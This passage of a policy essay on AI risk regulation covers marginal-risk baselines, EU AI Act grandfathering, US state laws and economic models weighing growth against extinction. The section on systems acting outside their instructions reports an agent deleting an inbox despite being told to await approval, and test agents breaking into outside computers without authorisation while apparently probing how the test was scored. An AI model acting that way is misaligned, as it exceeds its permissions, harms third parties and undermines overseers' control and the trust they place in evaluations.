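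Models have become much more capable since then. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on simulated networks called cyber ranges, one of which requires a 32-step attack on a company. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, found a marked improvement over earlier models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in three of ten attempts. AISI later reported that a newer version completed it in six of ten. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, which The Decoder says simulates an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

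Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version is twice as good. But a small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of completing a long attack. If every step is equally hard and independent of the others, a model that succeeds at 96.3 per cent of steps completes all 32 about 30 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds at 98.4 per cent completes them about 60 per cent of the time. An attacker who can keep trying does not need a high success rate. At 30 per cent per attempt, five attempts give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success.

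Repeated attempts are riskier for an attacker when somebody is watching, but AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring. Sceptics also point out, in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that GPT-5.5's release caused no catastrophe. This is good evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a short period of use cannot rule out a rare and severe attack.

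Cyberattack is the case where AI might reduce the total harm, because defenders can use the same models to repair software before anyone attacks it. But the worst attacks could still become more harmful. Even using only old techniques, thousands of copies of a model could attack thousands of networks in the same hour, more than a human team could.

### Systems that act outside their instructions

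Employees exceed their authority, and programs do things their programmers did not intend. In 1988 a graduate student released a worm that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers, apparently many more than he had expected. AI agents, which use software on a person's behalf, now cause similar trouble. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a test of agents' safety in office work, cites a security researcher at Meta who reported that an agent began deleting her inbox after she had told it to wait for her approval.

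More serious incidents followed in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had broken into outside organisations' computers without authorisation. The developers were evaluating the agents' hacking ability and had asked them to attack other targets. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the OpenAI case, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. A break-in is an old kind of harm, and the damage was far from catastrophic. But no person had chosen the victims, so the threat of punishment, which deters some human hackers, could not have protected them directly.

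Here AI can also replace something riskier, such as a careless clerk or a badly written program. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose comparing an AI system directly with the process it would replace, because a company often cannot establish the right answers needed to score either one. They note that people consider some long-standing systems safe only "by convention". An office that demands proof that an AI agent is reliable but has never counted its clerks' mistakes may well be showing new-risk bias.

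*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, AI Now Institute, 2025) rejects average human performance as a safety standard because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. Suppose a clerk wrongly deletes one file in 1,000 and an AI agent wrongly deletes one in 2,000. The agent is safer on average, but if its wrong deletions all happen in one afternoon, the company may lose every record of one customer.

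AI would be a new class of hazard if a system escaped its developers' control and nobody could recover it, because no familiar process provides a comparison. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates other dangers by working out how likely they are without language models and then how much the models add, but it notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. Companies' policies are also poorly designed to find unforeseen hazards. Stelling and colleagues found that only Meta committed to looking for new kinds of risk after releasing a model.

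### Marginal risk and its shifting baseline

If AI is only a new source of an old hazard, it seems fair to judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline. Suppose a certain kind of attack has a 1 per cent chance each year without AI, and a new model raises this to 1.1 per cent, a marginal risk of 0.1 percentage points. A regulator who allowed a total risk of only 0.01 per cent would have to refuse every model, even one that added no risk, and the risk would still be 1 per cent.

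Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their co-authors make this case for downloadable models. Showing that a model gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen proves little if the same information is on Wikipedia. They ask analysts to identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show what the model adds, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse and found that six left out part of this analysis. But using the same method, they also found that image models had considerably increased the number of sexual images made without consent, because users could adapt the models to depict a particular person.

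Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their marginal-risk method does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks or cover unknown dangers, and they do not address AI takeover. Koessler and colleagues recommend using marginal risk for hazards that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for hazards it creates. They say a limit should apply to the absolute increase in risk, because 5 per cent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 per cent more from shark attacks.

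The defect appears when a regulator has to choose the baseline. Suppose each new model is allowed to add up to 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, and every developer uses the full allowance.

| Models released | Yearly chance of an attack | Added since the last model | Added since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
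| 10 | 2.0% | 0.1 points | 1.0 point |
| 20 | 3.0% | 0.1 points | 2.0 points |

If the regulator compares each model with the last one, all 20 pass, even though together they triple the danger. She would stop the second model if she compared it with the world before AI. Limiting each model's percentage increase in danger over the last is worse, because the increases compound. If each of the 17 changes of leader on Epoch's index between 2024 and 2026 had increased the danger by 10 per cent, together they would have multiplied it by five.

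*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that this could happen as developers shift towards a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. Ziosi and colleagues call the result a "boiling frog" problem. AISI's results suggest a further gap. The later version of Mythos Preview was more capable but was not a new model, so a check made only when a developer announces a new model would miss the increase.

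*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen companies with published safety policies used competitors' models as a baseline or suggested that they might. OpenAI's policy, for example, let the company weaken its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones, but only if overall risk did not rise meaningfully. OpenAI also had to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

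The reasoning is sound if a criminal who cannot use one model can switch to the other. But he may not know that the other model is less protected, or he may get more help by combining the two. Accidents also become more common as more people use unsafe models. If two models each have an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99 per cent, nearly double the chance with one model.

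Williams and colleagues use the example of a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer, to show a problem with counting only marginal risk. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, so the mine's marginal contribution is zero. Some courts would still hold every owner liable. The developers of two equally dangerous AI models can make the same argument by pointing to each other's model, even if removing both would make people much safer. A rule that counts only marginal risk therefore lets the most careless developer set the standard, and models already released, even if no law exempts them, weaken the rule for new ones.

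European transport regulators use a similar principle more safely, requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. This allows no increase in risk from one system to the next, and a new train usually replaces an old one. But a new AI model is usually used alongside existing ones, so a rule designed for replacements lets total risk grow.

A regulator could avoid this by fixing the baseline at a past date and capping the total risk that all models together may add, but would then have to decide who may use the allowance. If the cap in the example were 1 percentage point and the allowance were first come, first served, the first ten models would use it up and every later entrant would be shut out, however careful it was.

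Khlaaf and Myers West would start from an absolute risk threshold chosen through democratic debate, as they say happened with nuclear power. They do not discuss marginal risk by name, but their proposal avoids its shifting baseline, because a fixed threshold does not loosen when a competitor becomes careless. They also deny that new technology makes misuse a new problem, and they call existential risk from AI speculative. Their demand for strictness therefore cannot rest on a special fear of AI. They want AI systems in weapons and infrastructure to meet the standards that older systems in the same roles must already meet.

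### Novelty and scale

People arguing about premise 3 often confuse how new a hazard is with how much harm it could do. In this table, "bounded" means that civilisation would certainly survive the harm, even if many people died.

| | Bounded harm | Civilisation-wide harm |
|---|---|---|
| Old hazard | Coal smoke, fraud, ordinary hacking | Nuclear war, a pandemic of a known disease |
| New hazard | Side effects of a new drug, emotional dependence on chatbots | A pathogen worse than any in nature, an AI system that nobody can bring back under control |

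New-risk bias means setting a stricter limit for new hazards (the bottom row) than for old hazards of the same scale (the top row of the same column). A strict AI tolerance concerns the large-scale hazards in the right-hand column. If its advocates would apply the same limit to an old hazard of the same size and probability, they are responding to scale rather than newness, and premise 3 is false of them. Premise 3 is true of someone who would forbid a chatbot to give advice that any library provides.

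Regulators adjusted risk limits to the scale of possible harm well before modern AI. Chauncey Starr, the nuclear engineer whom Khlaaf and Myers West credit with founding modern risk analysis, recommended that nuclear power should cause no more than about one death a year for every 10,000 people. A machine with a one in 10,000 yearly chance of killing everyone would just meet that limit, because each person's chance of dying that year would be one in 10,000. Engineers therefore also consider *societal risk*, the probability of a single event that kills many people. AI developers follow the same logic in their own policies, which typically focus on a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks, according to the industry's Frontier Model Forum.

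But scale is easy to assert. Before large particle colliders were started, some people feared that a collision might destroy the Earth. Physicists found that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying it. An advocate of a strict AI tolerance needs evidence that AI is a new class of hazard, and there is no comparable natural record for AI that could settle the question either way.

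Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that frontier AI is a new class of hazard in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They expect people to remain in control of AI and think that ordinary methods, such as limiting what a system can access, will work against most failures. They recommend making society more resilient to many kinds of harm, and they warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would do damage if AI turns out to be a normal technology. On their view, most AI hazards are old hazards from a new source, and a strict risk tolerance is a mistake whether or not it is motivated by AI's novelty.

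Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run hospitals or power grids. It is less reassuring about attackers, who can use a new tool without a regulator's approval. It also would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, which happened while developers were still testing their agents. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better-isolated tests would have prevented them, and they may be right. They would then disagree with their critics about whether such precautions will keep working as models become more capable, and comparisons with boilers and sweeteners provide little evidence about that.

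### Pathogen research and nuclear weapons

If strictness should follow scale, old hazards on the right side of the table should face strict rules too. Smallpox, which is among the oldest hazards, is also among the most tightly controlled. International agreements allow only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, to keep the virus, and the World Health Organization must approve their research on it.

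The rules for other dangerous pathogens are less consistent. In 2014 the American government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it resumed funding them, subject to special review. In 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension. These measures apply mainly to government-funded work, and none sets a risk limit like one in 100 million a year.

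The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* describes a hypothetical, badly secured laboratory with a 1 per cent chance each month of causing a pandemic. That is about 11 per cent a year, and a second such laboratory would raise the total to about 21 per cent. Few people would accept the second laboratory just because the first already existed. As Williams and colleagues note, biosecurity officials do sometimes reason this way about a virus that many laboratories already handle, but they do so under close supervision.

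To test for bias against new risks, suppose a laboratory could create the same dangerous virus with or without the help of an AI model. Someone who demands a risk limit of one in 100 million when the laboratory uses AI, but accepts one in 1,000 when it does not, is treating AI more strictly because it is new. Applying the stricter limit in both cases avoids this bias, but it means opposing some research that governments now permit.

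Nuclear weapons are a harder test because they have existed since 1945 and nobody has shown that the yearly chance of a nuclear war is anywhere near as low as one in 100 million. Critics of a strict AI tolerance can fairly say that society already lives with a civilisation-wide hazard that would fail it. But no regulator judged that hazard acceptable by comparing it with a tolerance. Governments built the weapons in war and keep them partly because their rivals do, and no country can remove the danger alone. If the limit applies to the combined risk of catastrophe, the danger of nuclear war also leaves less room for risk from AI.

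The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the main treaty on nuclear weapons, treats old and new nuclear powers differently. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967, and forbids its other members to acquire one. This is a form of grandfathering, although the treaty also commits the recognised powers to negotiate towards disarmament. Countries without nuclear weapons have long complained that the arrangement is unfair, but few of them argue that every country should be allowed to build them.

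## Exemptions for AI models already on the market

The European Union's AI Act also treats systems differently according to when they reached the market. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, with its heaviest duties reserved for *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists uses that can make a system high-risk, such as ranking job applicants or marking exams. Systems can also be high-risk under Annex I if they are parts of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. The provider, normally the company that sells the system, must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. It must also put the system through a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements, before selling it. Article 111 excuses many systems that reached the market before these duties applied.

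### Which systems are exempt

The EU rewrote part of Article 111 in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the current article, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

| Already on the market | Cut-off | What the provider must do |
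|---|---|---|
| High-risk system listed in Annex III | Before 2 December 2027 | Nothing, unless its design changes significantly |
| High-risk system under Annex I | Before 2 August 2028 | Nothing, unless its design changes significantly |
| High-risk system meant for public authorities | The same two dates | Comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
| Component of the EU's large databases on borders, asylum and criminal records | Before 2 August 2027 | Comply by 31 December 2030 |
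| General-purpose AI model | Before 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| System that generates text, images, audio or video | Before 2 August 2026 | Mark its output as AI-generated by 2 December 2026 |

Under the Act, only high-risk systems meant for private users get an exemption without an end date, like the one for coal boilers. The others get extra time to comply. The Act's bans apply to old systems as well as new ones.

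The exemption originally covered high-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026, the date that the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) still gave in May. The Omnibus postponed both the duties and the cut-off, by 16 months for Annex III and two years for Annex I. The later cut-off exempts more systems indefinitely. For example, a hiring tool first sold in 2027 would have had to comply from the start under the old dates, but now it never has to comply if its design stays the same.

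The exemption also covers copies. According to the Omnibus text on EUR-Lex, a provider that lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the cut-off can keep selling units of the same type and model afterwards. The number of people subject to an exempt AI system can therefore grow for as long as customers want to buy it. The number of exempt boilers could only fall, because a utility that built another boiler to a 1970 design in 1985 could not claim the old exemption.

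### When a changed system counts as new

Under the European Commission's *Recital 177*, a significant change of design is equivalent in substance to a *substantial modification*, a term the AI Act uses for high-risk systems. CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose series on the subject had support from Apple, Microsoft and others, sets out the definition in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes its intended purpose. *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

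This resembles the modification trigger for American power plants, which applied to changes that increased emissions but not to routine maintenance. But no single quantity measures whether a hiring tool has become riskier, whereas engineers can estimate a boiler's emissions in tons.

The AI Act's definition also doesn't require the change to be for the worse. Retraining a tool to remove a bias affects its compliance, so on a literal reading it could end the exemption. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, which reflects the same legal concept, a change must create a new hazard or raise the level of risk to count. If the Commission reads the Act that way, a provider could make an old system safer and keep it exempt. CERRE reported in June 2026 that the Commission was still preparing guidelines on this.

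Another difficulty is that the test compares a system with its initial conformity assessment, which an exempt system may never have had under the Act. CERRE notes the same gap for general-purpose systems. A regulated system that keeps learning after its sale can change without counting as a new system if the provider planned the changes and the assessment covered them. An exempt system without an assessment cannot rely on this rule, so it might lose its exemption through a kind of change that a regulated competitor can make.

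CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for screening job applicants. If the retailer also uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, the modification is probably substantial. CERRE finds it harder to classify periodic retraining on recent applications, a lower cut-off for the shortlist, or the vendor's replacement of the underlying model with a newer version. Whoever makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system, so a retailer that adjusts an exempt tool could take on duties that its developer never had.

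In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to watch for complications afterwards. The second system is less sensitive for patients with low scores. When the first vendor recalibrates its scores, the second system may miss more complications, although nobody has changed its design. A trigger applied to each system separately can miss a change in the danger to the patient.

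### Whether to upgrade an exempt system

Suppose a company has sold a tool for ranking job applicants since 2026, and the tool wrongly rejects 4 per cent of qualified people. In 2028 the company could replace the underlying model and cut that to 2 per cent. The work would cost €200,000 and bring in an extra €600,000 over three years, a gain of €400,000. But if replacing the model ends the tool's exemption, the company must also pay €250,000 for the first assessment and €100,000 a year for records and monitoring, a total of €550,000 over the three years. The upgrade would then lose €150,000, so the company keeps the old model. If 100,000 qualified people a year apply through the tool, it wrongly rejects 2,000 more of them each year than the upgraded version would.

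If the old tool had to meet the same requirements, the company would owe the €550,000 whether or not it upgraded, so it would upgrade as long as the tool earned enough to be worth keeping. It would also upgrade an exempt tool if the duties cost less than €400,000. Under the EU's product guide, providers of systems that have already passed an assessment need not repeat tests on the parts an upgrade doesn't affect, which reduces their costs. A company upgrading an exempt system may have no such tests to reuse.

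Competition can make upgrading the better choice. Employers may leave a ranking tool that falls behind its rivals, whereas electricity customers have no reason to switch, because an old boiler produces the same electricity as a new one. If the company would also lose €200,000 from existing customers by not upgrading, then upgrading leaves it €50,000 better off. This pressure depends on customers noticing the fault, and an employer is unlikely to notice the qualified applicants it never interviewed.

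### Reasons for the exemption and objections to it

The European Commission gives three reasons for exempting existing systems: legal certainty, time for companies to adapt, and the continued use of systems that people already depend on. The Omnibus text on EUR-Lex adds that the technical standards were late and that many countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

Late standards are a good reason to postpone the duties, because a company can't easily prove that it complies with unfinished requirements. They are a weaker reason for a permanent exemption, since the standards will presumably be finished eventually. A hospital's need to keep using a diagnostic system also justifies only a grace period, which is what the Act gives public authorities. A provider that designed its system before 2024 can fairly argue that it relied on earlier law. But a provider that launches one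 in late 2027 will have had more than three years' notice of the Act, much like the utilities that designed coal plants after 1963 anticipating stricter rules.

Agent Liability EU reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the combination of the delay and Article 111 "a loophole". HumanXAI (2026) reports that critics worry providers will rush to release systems before December 2027. Utilities probably could not plan coal plants fast enough to do this in 1977, but AI companies had 16 months after the Omnibus took effect, and many can release software in far less time. They could also release a basic version before the deadline, but Article 111 gives them little protection if they then improve it substantially.

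In January 2026, before the Omnibus passed, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that some rescheduling might be justified but did not want the core duties to depend too much on when standards appeared, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. They also warned against long periods in which companies could put high-risk systems on the market. Legislators addressed the first concern by setting fixed dates but did less about the second.

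Rights groups have objected most to the treatment of the EU's border and asylum databases. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition complained in 2024 that the Act's safeguards would not cover migrants in these systems until the end of the decade. The Omnibus left that deadline unchanged.

### General-purpose models and American state laws

A strict AI tolerance would concern general-purpose models much more than hiring tools, and the EU has set an end date for its exemption of existing general-purpose models. Those on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027, whether or not anyone changes them. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the 2025 cut-off, so it does not get the extra time. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including with fines, since 2 August 2026.

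According to PPC Land, the Commission's 2025 guidelines state that providers "may face various challenges" in meeting the 2027 deadline. One challenge is that a developer cannot change how it trained a finished model. The guidelines do not require the developer to retrain the model or remove what the model has learned where this is impossible, though the developer must disclose and justify the gap. Impossibility is a better argument for an exemption than reliance on earlier law, but it excuses only duties about how the developer trained the model. The developer can still test an old model for dangerous abilities and, if it hosts the model itself, restrict who uses it.

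California's SB 53 places most of its duties on developers. According to the National Law Review, it covers anyone who has trained a large enough model or begun to train one, so the law still applies to a company whose only frontier model is an old one. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a large developer's safety framework must apply to its frontier models, and the analysis does not distinguish between earlier and later ones.

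SB 53 treats transparency reports differently, requiring one only when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A model already deployed when the law took effect in January 2026 needs no report until its developer modifies it substantially. Each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so these companies largely determine when a modified model needs a report. They probably have little incentive to avoid the requirement, because publishing a report costs far less than installing a scrubber.

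New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, so it probably treats earlier models in much the same way. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under Illinois's SB 315, whether a developer must comply also depends on its revenue, regardless of a model's age. None of the three states has given existing frontier models an exemption comparable to the one for coal boilers.

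### How far the comparison with coal holds

About 2 per cent of the coal boilers active in 1977 closed each year, on average, over the next four decades. Popular AI models leave service much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and planned to remove it from ChatGPT that October. If half of the remaining exempt AI systems left service each year, about one in six of those in use in December 2027 would still be in use by August 2030, compared with about 94 per cent at the boilers' rate.

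But GPT-5.5 was due to stay available through OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build the model into their products. A hiring tool can therefore keep using a model that the public no longer sees. When OpenAI removes the model from the API too, the tool's provider will have to switch to another one, which may be a substantial modification. A model developer's schedule can therefore end an exemption that the tool's provider wanted to keep.

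A provider can avoid this by building its system on open weights, which it can run on its own computers indefinitely. The exemption therefore favors products whose parts never change. It may last longest for simple statistical tools, such as those banks use to score loan applicants, because they need no outside model and replacing them disrupts a lot of other software. Public agencies also keep software for many years, but their systems must comply by 2030. A privately run hospital or insurer might keep an exempt system for much longer.

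Open-weight models remain available because their developers cannot recall published copies, which has little to do with Article 111. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 and cannot retrieve the copies, whatever the Act requires of it by August 2027. An end date works for a boiler because an inspector can find the boiler and shut it down. For published weights, a government has to act before release or rely on other defences. The copies remain part of the baseline against which developers measure marginal risk.

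The comparison with coal boilers fits some AI risks better than others. An old hiring tool may make more mistakes than its successor, just as an old boiler usually pollutes more than a new one. But an older general-purpose model tends to pose less risk of catastrophic misuse, because it is usually less capable of helping someone design a pathogen or break into a network. A rule that kept people using 2025 models would deny them the benefits of later ones. It would increase the risk of catastrophe only if the newer models' better safeguards outweighed their greater abilities, or if people turned to unprotected open-weight models instead.

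## Whether consistency means relaxing the new or tightening the old

According to premise 4 of the consistency objection, a government that treats a new hazard more strictly than an old one should relax the rule for the new one. The earlier example of an old coal plant and its possible replacement shows why this does not follow, since Congress could treat the two alike either by dropping the controls for the new plant or by requiring them for both. Suppose adding controls to the old plant would raise its cost above 33, the cost of a new plant with controls.

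| Rule | What the owner does | Cost | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls for new plants only | Keeps the old plant | 30 | 10 |
| No controls for either | Builds a new plant without controls | 28 | 4 |
| Controls for both | Builds a new plant with controls | 33 | 1 |

Dropping the controls costs less than keeping the exemption and leads to lower emissions. Requiring them for both plants costs 5 more than dropping them and prevents another 3 units of pollution, so it is the better remedy if each unit does more than about 1.7 of harm. The harm per unit can't be inferred from the fact that the present rules are unequal.

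Huber would compare a new product with the one it replaces. He thought one advantage was that this respects society's reluctance to regulate old risks hastily. But if Congress has been too lenient with the old product, the new one gets the same leniency. Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke start from the same unequal treatment of old and new risks, but they would regulate the old power plants. *Grandfathering Coal* (Revesz, Bumpers and colleagues, 2016) discusses presidents' attempts to do so, which some supporters of coal called a "war on coal". One attempt, the Clean Power Plan, would have limited carbon dioxide from existing power plants, but the Supreme Court suspended it and it never took effect.

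That history is a practical argument for premise 4, because legislators and courts may allow no improvement other than relaxing the rule for the new. It doesn't show that relaxing is the better remedy. Stavins again recommends a cap and tradable permits in *Regulating By Vintage*, but somebody still has to choose the cap, and a strict cap treats old and new plants as equally as a lax one does.

The choice is different for AI because a new model does not replace nuclear weapons or virus laboratories the way a new boiler can replace an old one. The case for relaxing a strict risk tolerance for AI therefore rests on what people would lose without AI.

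### The victims of strict rules

Those losses could be very large. If AI helped researchers develop treatments that saved 100,000 lives a year, a two-year delay would mean 200,000 more deaths. Nobody could name the victims, but their deaths would matter as much as deaths in an accident. Gillette and Krier, who disagreed with Huber about much else, accepted that avoiding risk also causes losses, and that governments should try to minimise total losses, including missed benefits. They added that it matters who bears the risk.

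Strict rules can also harm people by making them poorer. Econlib quotes Huber's claim that a 15 per cent rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risk by about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of income, since good health also helps people earn more.

Sunstein's objection that precaution can forbid every option applies only to strong versions of the precautionary principle. He accepts weak versions, which only let a government act before it is certain of harm. A strong version requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. One of his examples is a proposal to cut the permitted level of arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The cut would have cost over $200 million a year and might have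 saved as few as five lives a year or more than a hundred. The strong principle seems to require the lower limit. But the head of the EPA feared that the cost would close some local water systems and lead people to dig private wells containing even more arsenic. The principle therefore also forbids the lower limit.

A strict AI tolerance is narrower, because it covers only catastrophes. Its advocates can say that refusing AI may delay medicines but does not threaten extinction, so only deploying AI breaks the rule. This reply fails if AI would reduce some other risk of extinction. Suppose AI adds 3 in 100 million to the yearly chance of extinction but removes 2 in 100 million by helping to prevent pandemics. Deploying AI then adds more risk than Stuart Russell's more lenient limit of one in 100 million, and refusing it leaves in place a pandemic risk that also exceeds that limit. A government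 could still choose the option with the lower total risk, here refusing AI, but it would then be comparing risks instead of applying a fixed limit.

Sunstein also allows for strictness about the worst outcomes. He thinks a one in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention, and he objects to huge spending against one-in-a-billion dangers "unless the harm would be truly catastrophic".

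### Weighing growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that society uses an advanced AI for *T* years. Consumption per person grows at a rate *g* from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*), and humanity survives with probability e^(−*δT*), where *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction. To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and consumption then stays constant forever. Society chooses *T* to maximise

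e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*)),

where *u* is the utility of a year of life and death has a utility of zero. The size of the population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they do not affect the choice. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

*δ* × *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*).

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Valuing the life of an American with 40 years left at $10 million gives $250,000 a year. Average yearly consumption is about $40,000, so Jones sets *v* at 6 today. He assumes that AI would raise yearly growth from the historical US rate of 2 per cent to 10 per cent. He tries yearly extinction risks of 1 and 2 per cent, which he calls "completely made up".

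At 1 per cent, society should use AI until *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, the measure of risk aversion used earlier, which also determines how sharply the utility curve flattens as people get richer.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

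If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so people always have much to gain from more growth. If γ is 2, utility has a ceiling, and on Jones's figures an average American is already six-sevenths of the way there. Even infinite consumption would then justify at most a one in seven chance of extinction. The break-even risk is about 1.7 per cent a year. At 2 per cent, society should not use AI at all, whichever of the three values γ has.

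Longer lives are an exception, because extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Someone who has 40 years left and values every year equally would be indifferent between keeping them and taking a gamble with equal chances of immediate death and 80 more years. Jones finds that gains in life expectancy can make large extinction risks acceptable even if society hardly discounts the future. Someone who cares about future people may object that extinction, unlike death from old age, also prevents later generations from living.

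Even the cautious results allow far more risk than Russell's limit. With *v* at 6, a one in 100 million chance of extinction is worth accepting for a permanent rise in consumption of 6 parts in 100 million, or about a quarter of a cent a year for the average American. Almost any useful technology would raise consumption by at least that much. This is a strong argument for relaxing a strict AI tolerance, if the model is right about the alternatives.

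But the model assumes that a society without AI never gets richer. If people could have the same growth safely by waiting ten years, using AI now would gain them only those ten years. With a discount rate of 1 per cent, the break-even risk falls from 1.7 to about 0.16 per cent a year. That is still much higher than one in 100 million. To get that low, society would have to discount the future so little that people living ten million years from now still counted for a lot. A limit as strict as Russell's is therefore justified only if the discount rate is extremely low or the benefits of AI are much smaller than Jones assumes.

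In an online extension of the paper, Tom Houlden (2024) considered whether society should pause before using AI. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code and said that in a corrected version, pausing was the best choice for some parameter values.

The same value of life also justifies heavy spending on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year, depending on how much the spending reduced the risk. Most of his scenarios justify spending at least 1 per cent, even without counting future generations. Jones noted in a draft that the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per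 cent. Anyone who uses his first paper to argue for a looser tolerance should therefore also consider making developers spend far more on safety.

### Benefits that the critics leave out

Critics who count the victims of strict rules often overlook the people those rules help unintentionally. In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), Rascoff and Revesz complained that weighing the danger a rule targets against the new dangers it creates counts harmful side effects and ignores beneficial ones. For example, stricter limits on carbon monoxide from cars cleaned the air, as intended, but also greatly reduced accidental deaths and suicides from exhaust fumes. Policies against greenhouse gases can also reduce ordinary air pollution.

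Leaving out side benefits can reverse a decision. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion, prevents 100 deaths from the risk it targets, causes 30 through substitutes and prevents 50 others as a side effect. At $10 million a life, an analyst who leaves out the 50 values the rule at $700 million and rejects it. The full count is 120 lives, or $1.2 billion, so the rule is worth having.

Rascoff and Revesz think institutions reinforce this bias, because agencies tend to overlook both beneficial and harmful side effects, while White House reviewers and the courts give more attention to the harmful ones. Rascoff and Revesz also question the argument, which Huber used his income comparison to make, that a rule's cost harms people by making them poorer. Sunstein, who supports comparing risks in this way, cited their article the following year and accepted that some rules reduce dangers they did not target.

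A strict AI tolerance could also have side benefits. Tighter security to keep a model from escaping would make it harder to steal, and better ways to check a model's behaviour could make its medical advice more reliable. An analyst who counts delayed medicines against the tolerance should count these benefits in its favour. Counting both, as Rascoff and Revesz argue for, removes a bias towards relaxing the rule, but the complete count could still support relaxing it.

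### The reversal test

"The Reversal Test" (2006), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, proposes a check for unjustified attachment to the status quo. If someone thinks that either raising or lowering some quantity would make things worse, she needs to explain why its present value is about the best one. If she can't, she may prefer that value only because it is the present one.

Suppose a government has adopted a risk limit of one in 100 million, and an official opposes loosening it to one in a million. She should then consider tightening it to one in 10 billion. If she opposes that too, because people would lose too many of AI's benefits, she accepts that safety has to be weighed against benefits and must explain why the present limit strikes the right balance. She might have a good answer. If loosening the limit would add 99 units of expected harm and 15 of benefit, while tightening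 it would prevent 1 unit of harm and lose 40 of benefit, she is right to reject both. Any change from the best limit makes things worse, so rejecting both changes is not in itself a sign of bias.

Nobody has reliable estimates of this kind for AI, so neither she nor a critic who prefers a looser number can yet defend an exact figure this way. No government has adopted Russell's limit. For now, the test challenges people who oppose both a strict tolerance and any weakening of companies' existing safety policies. It also challenges legislators who would neither tighten nor relax the rules for old coal boilers.

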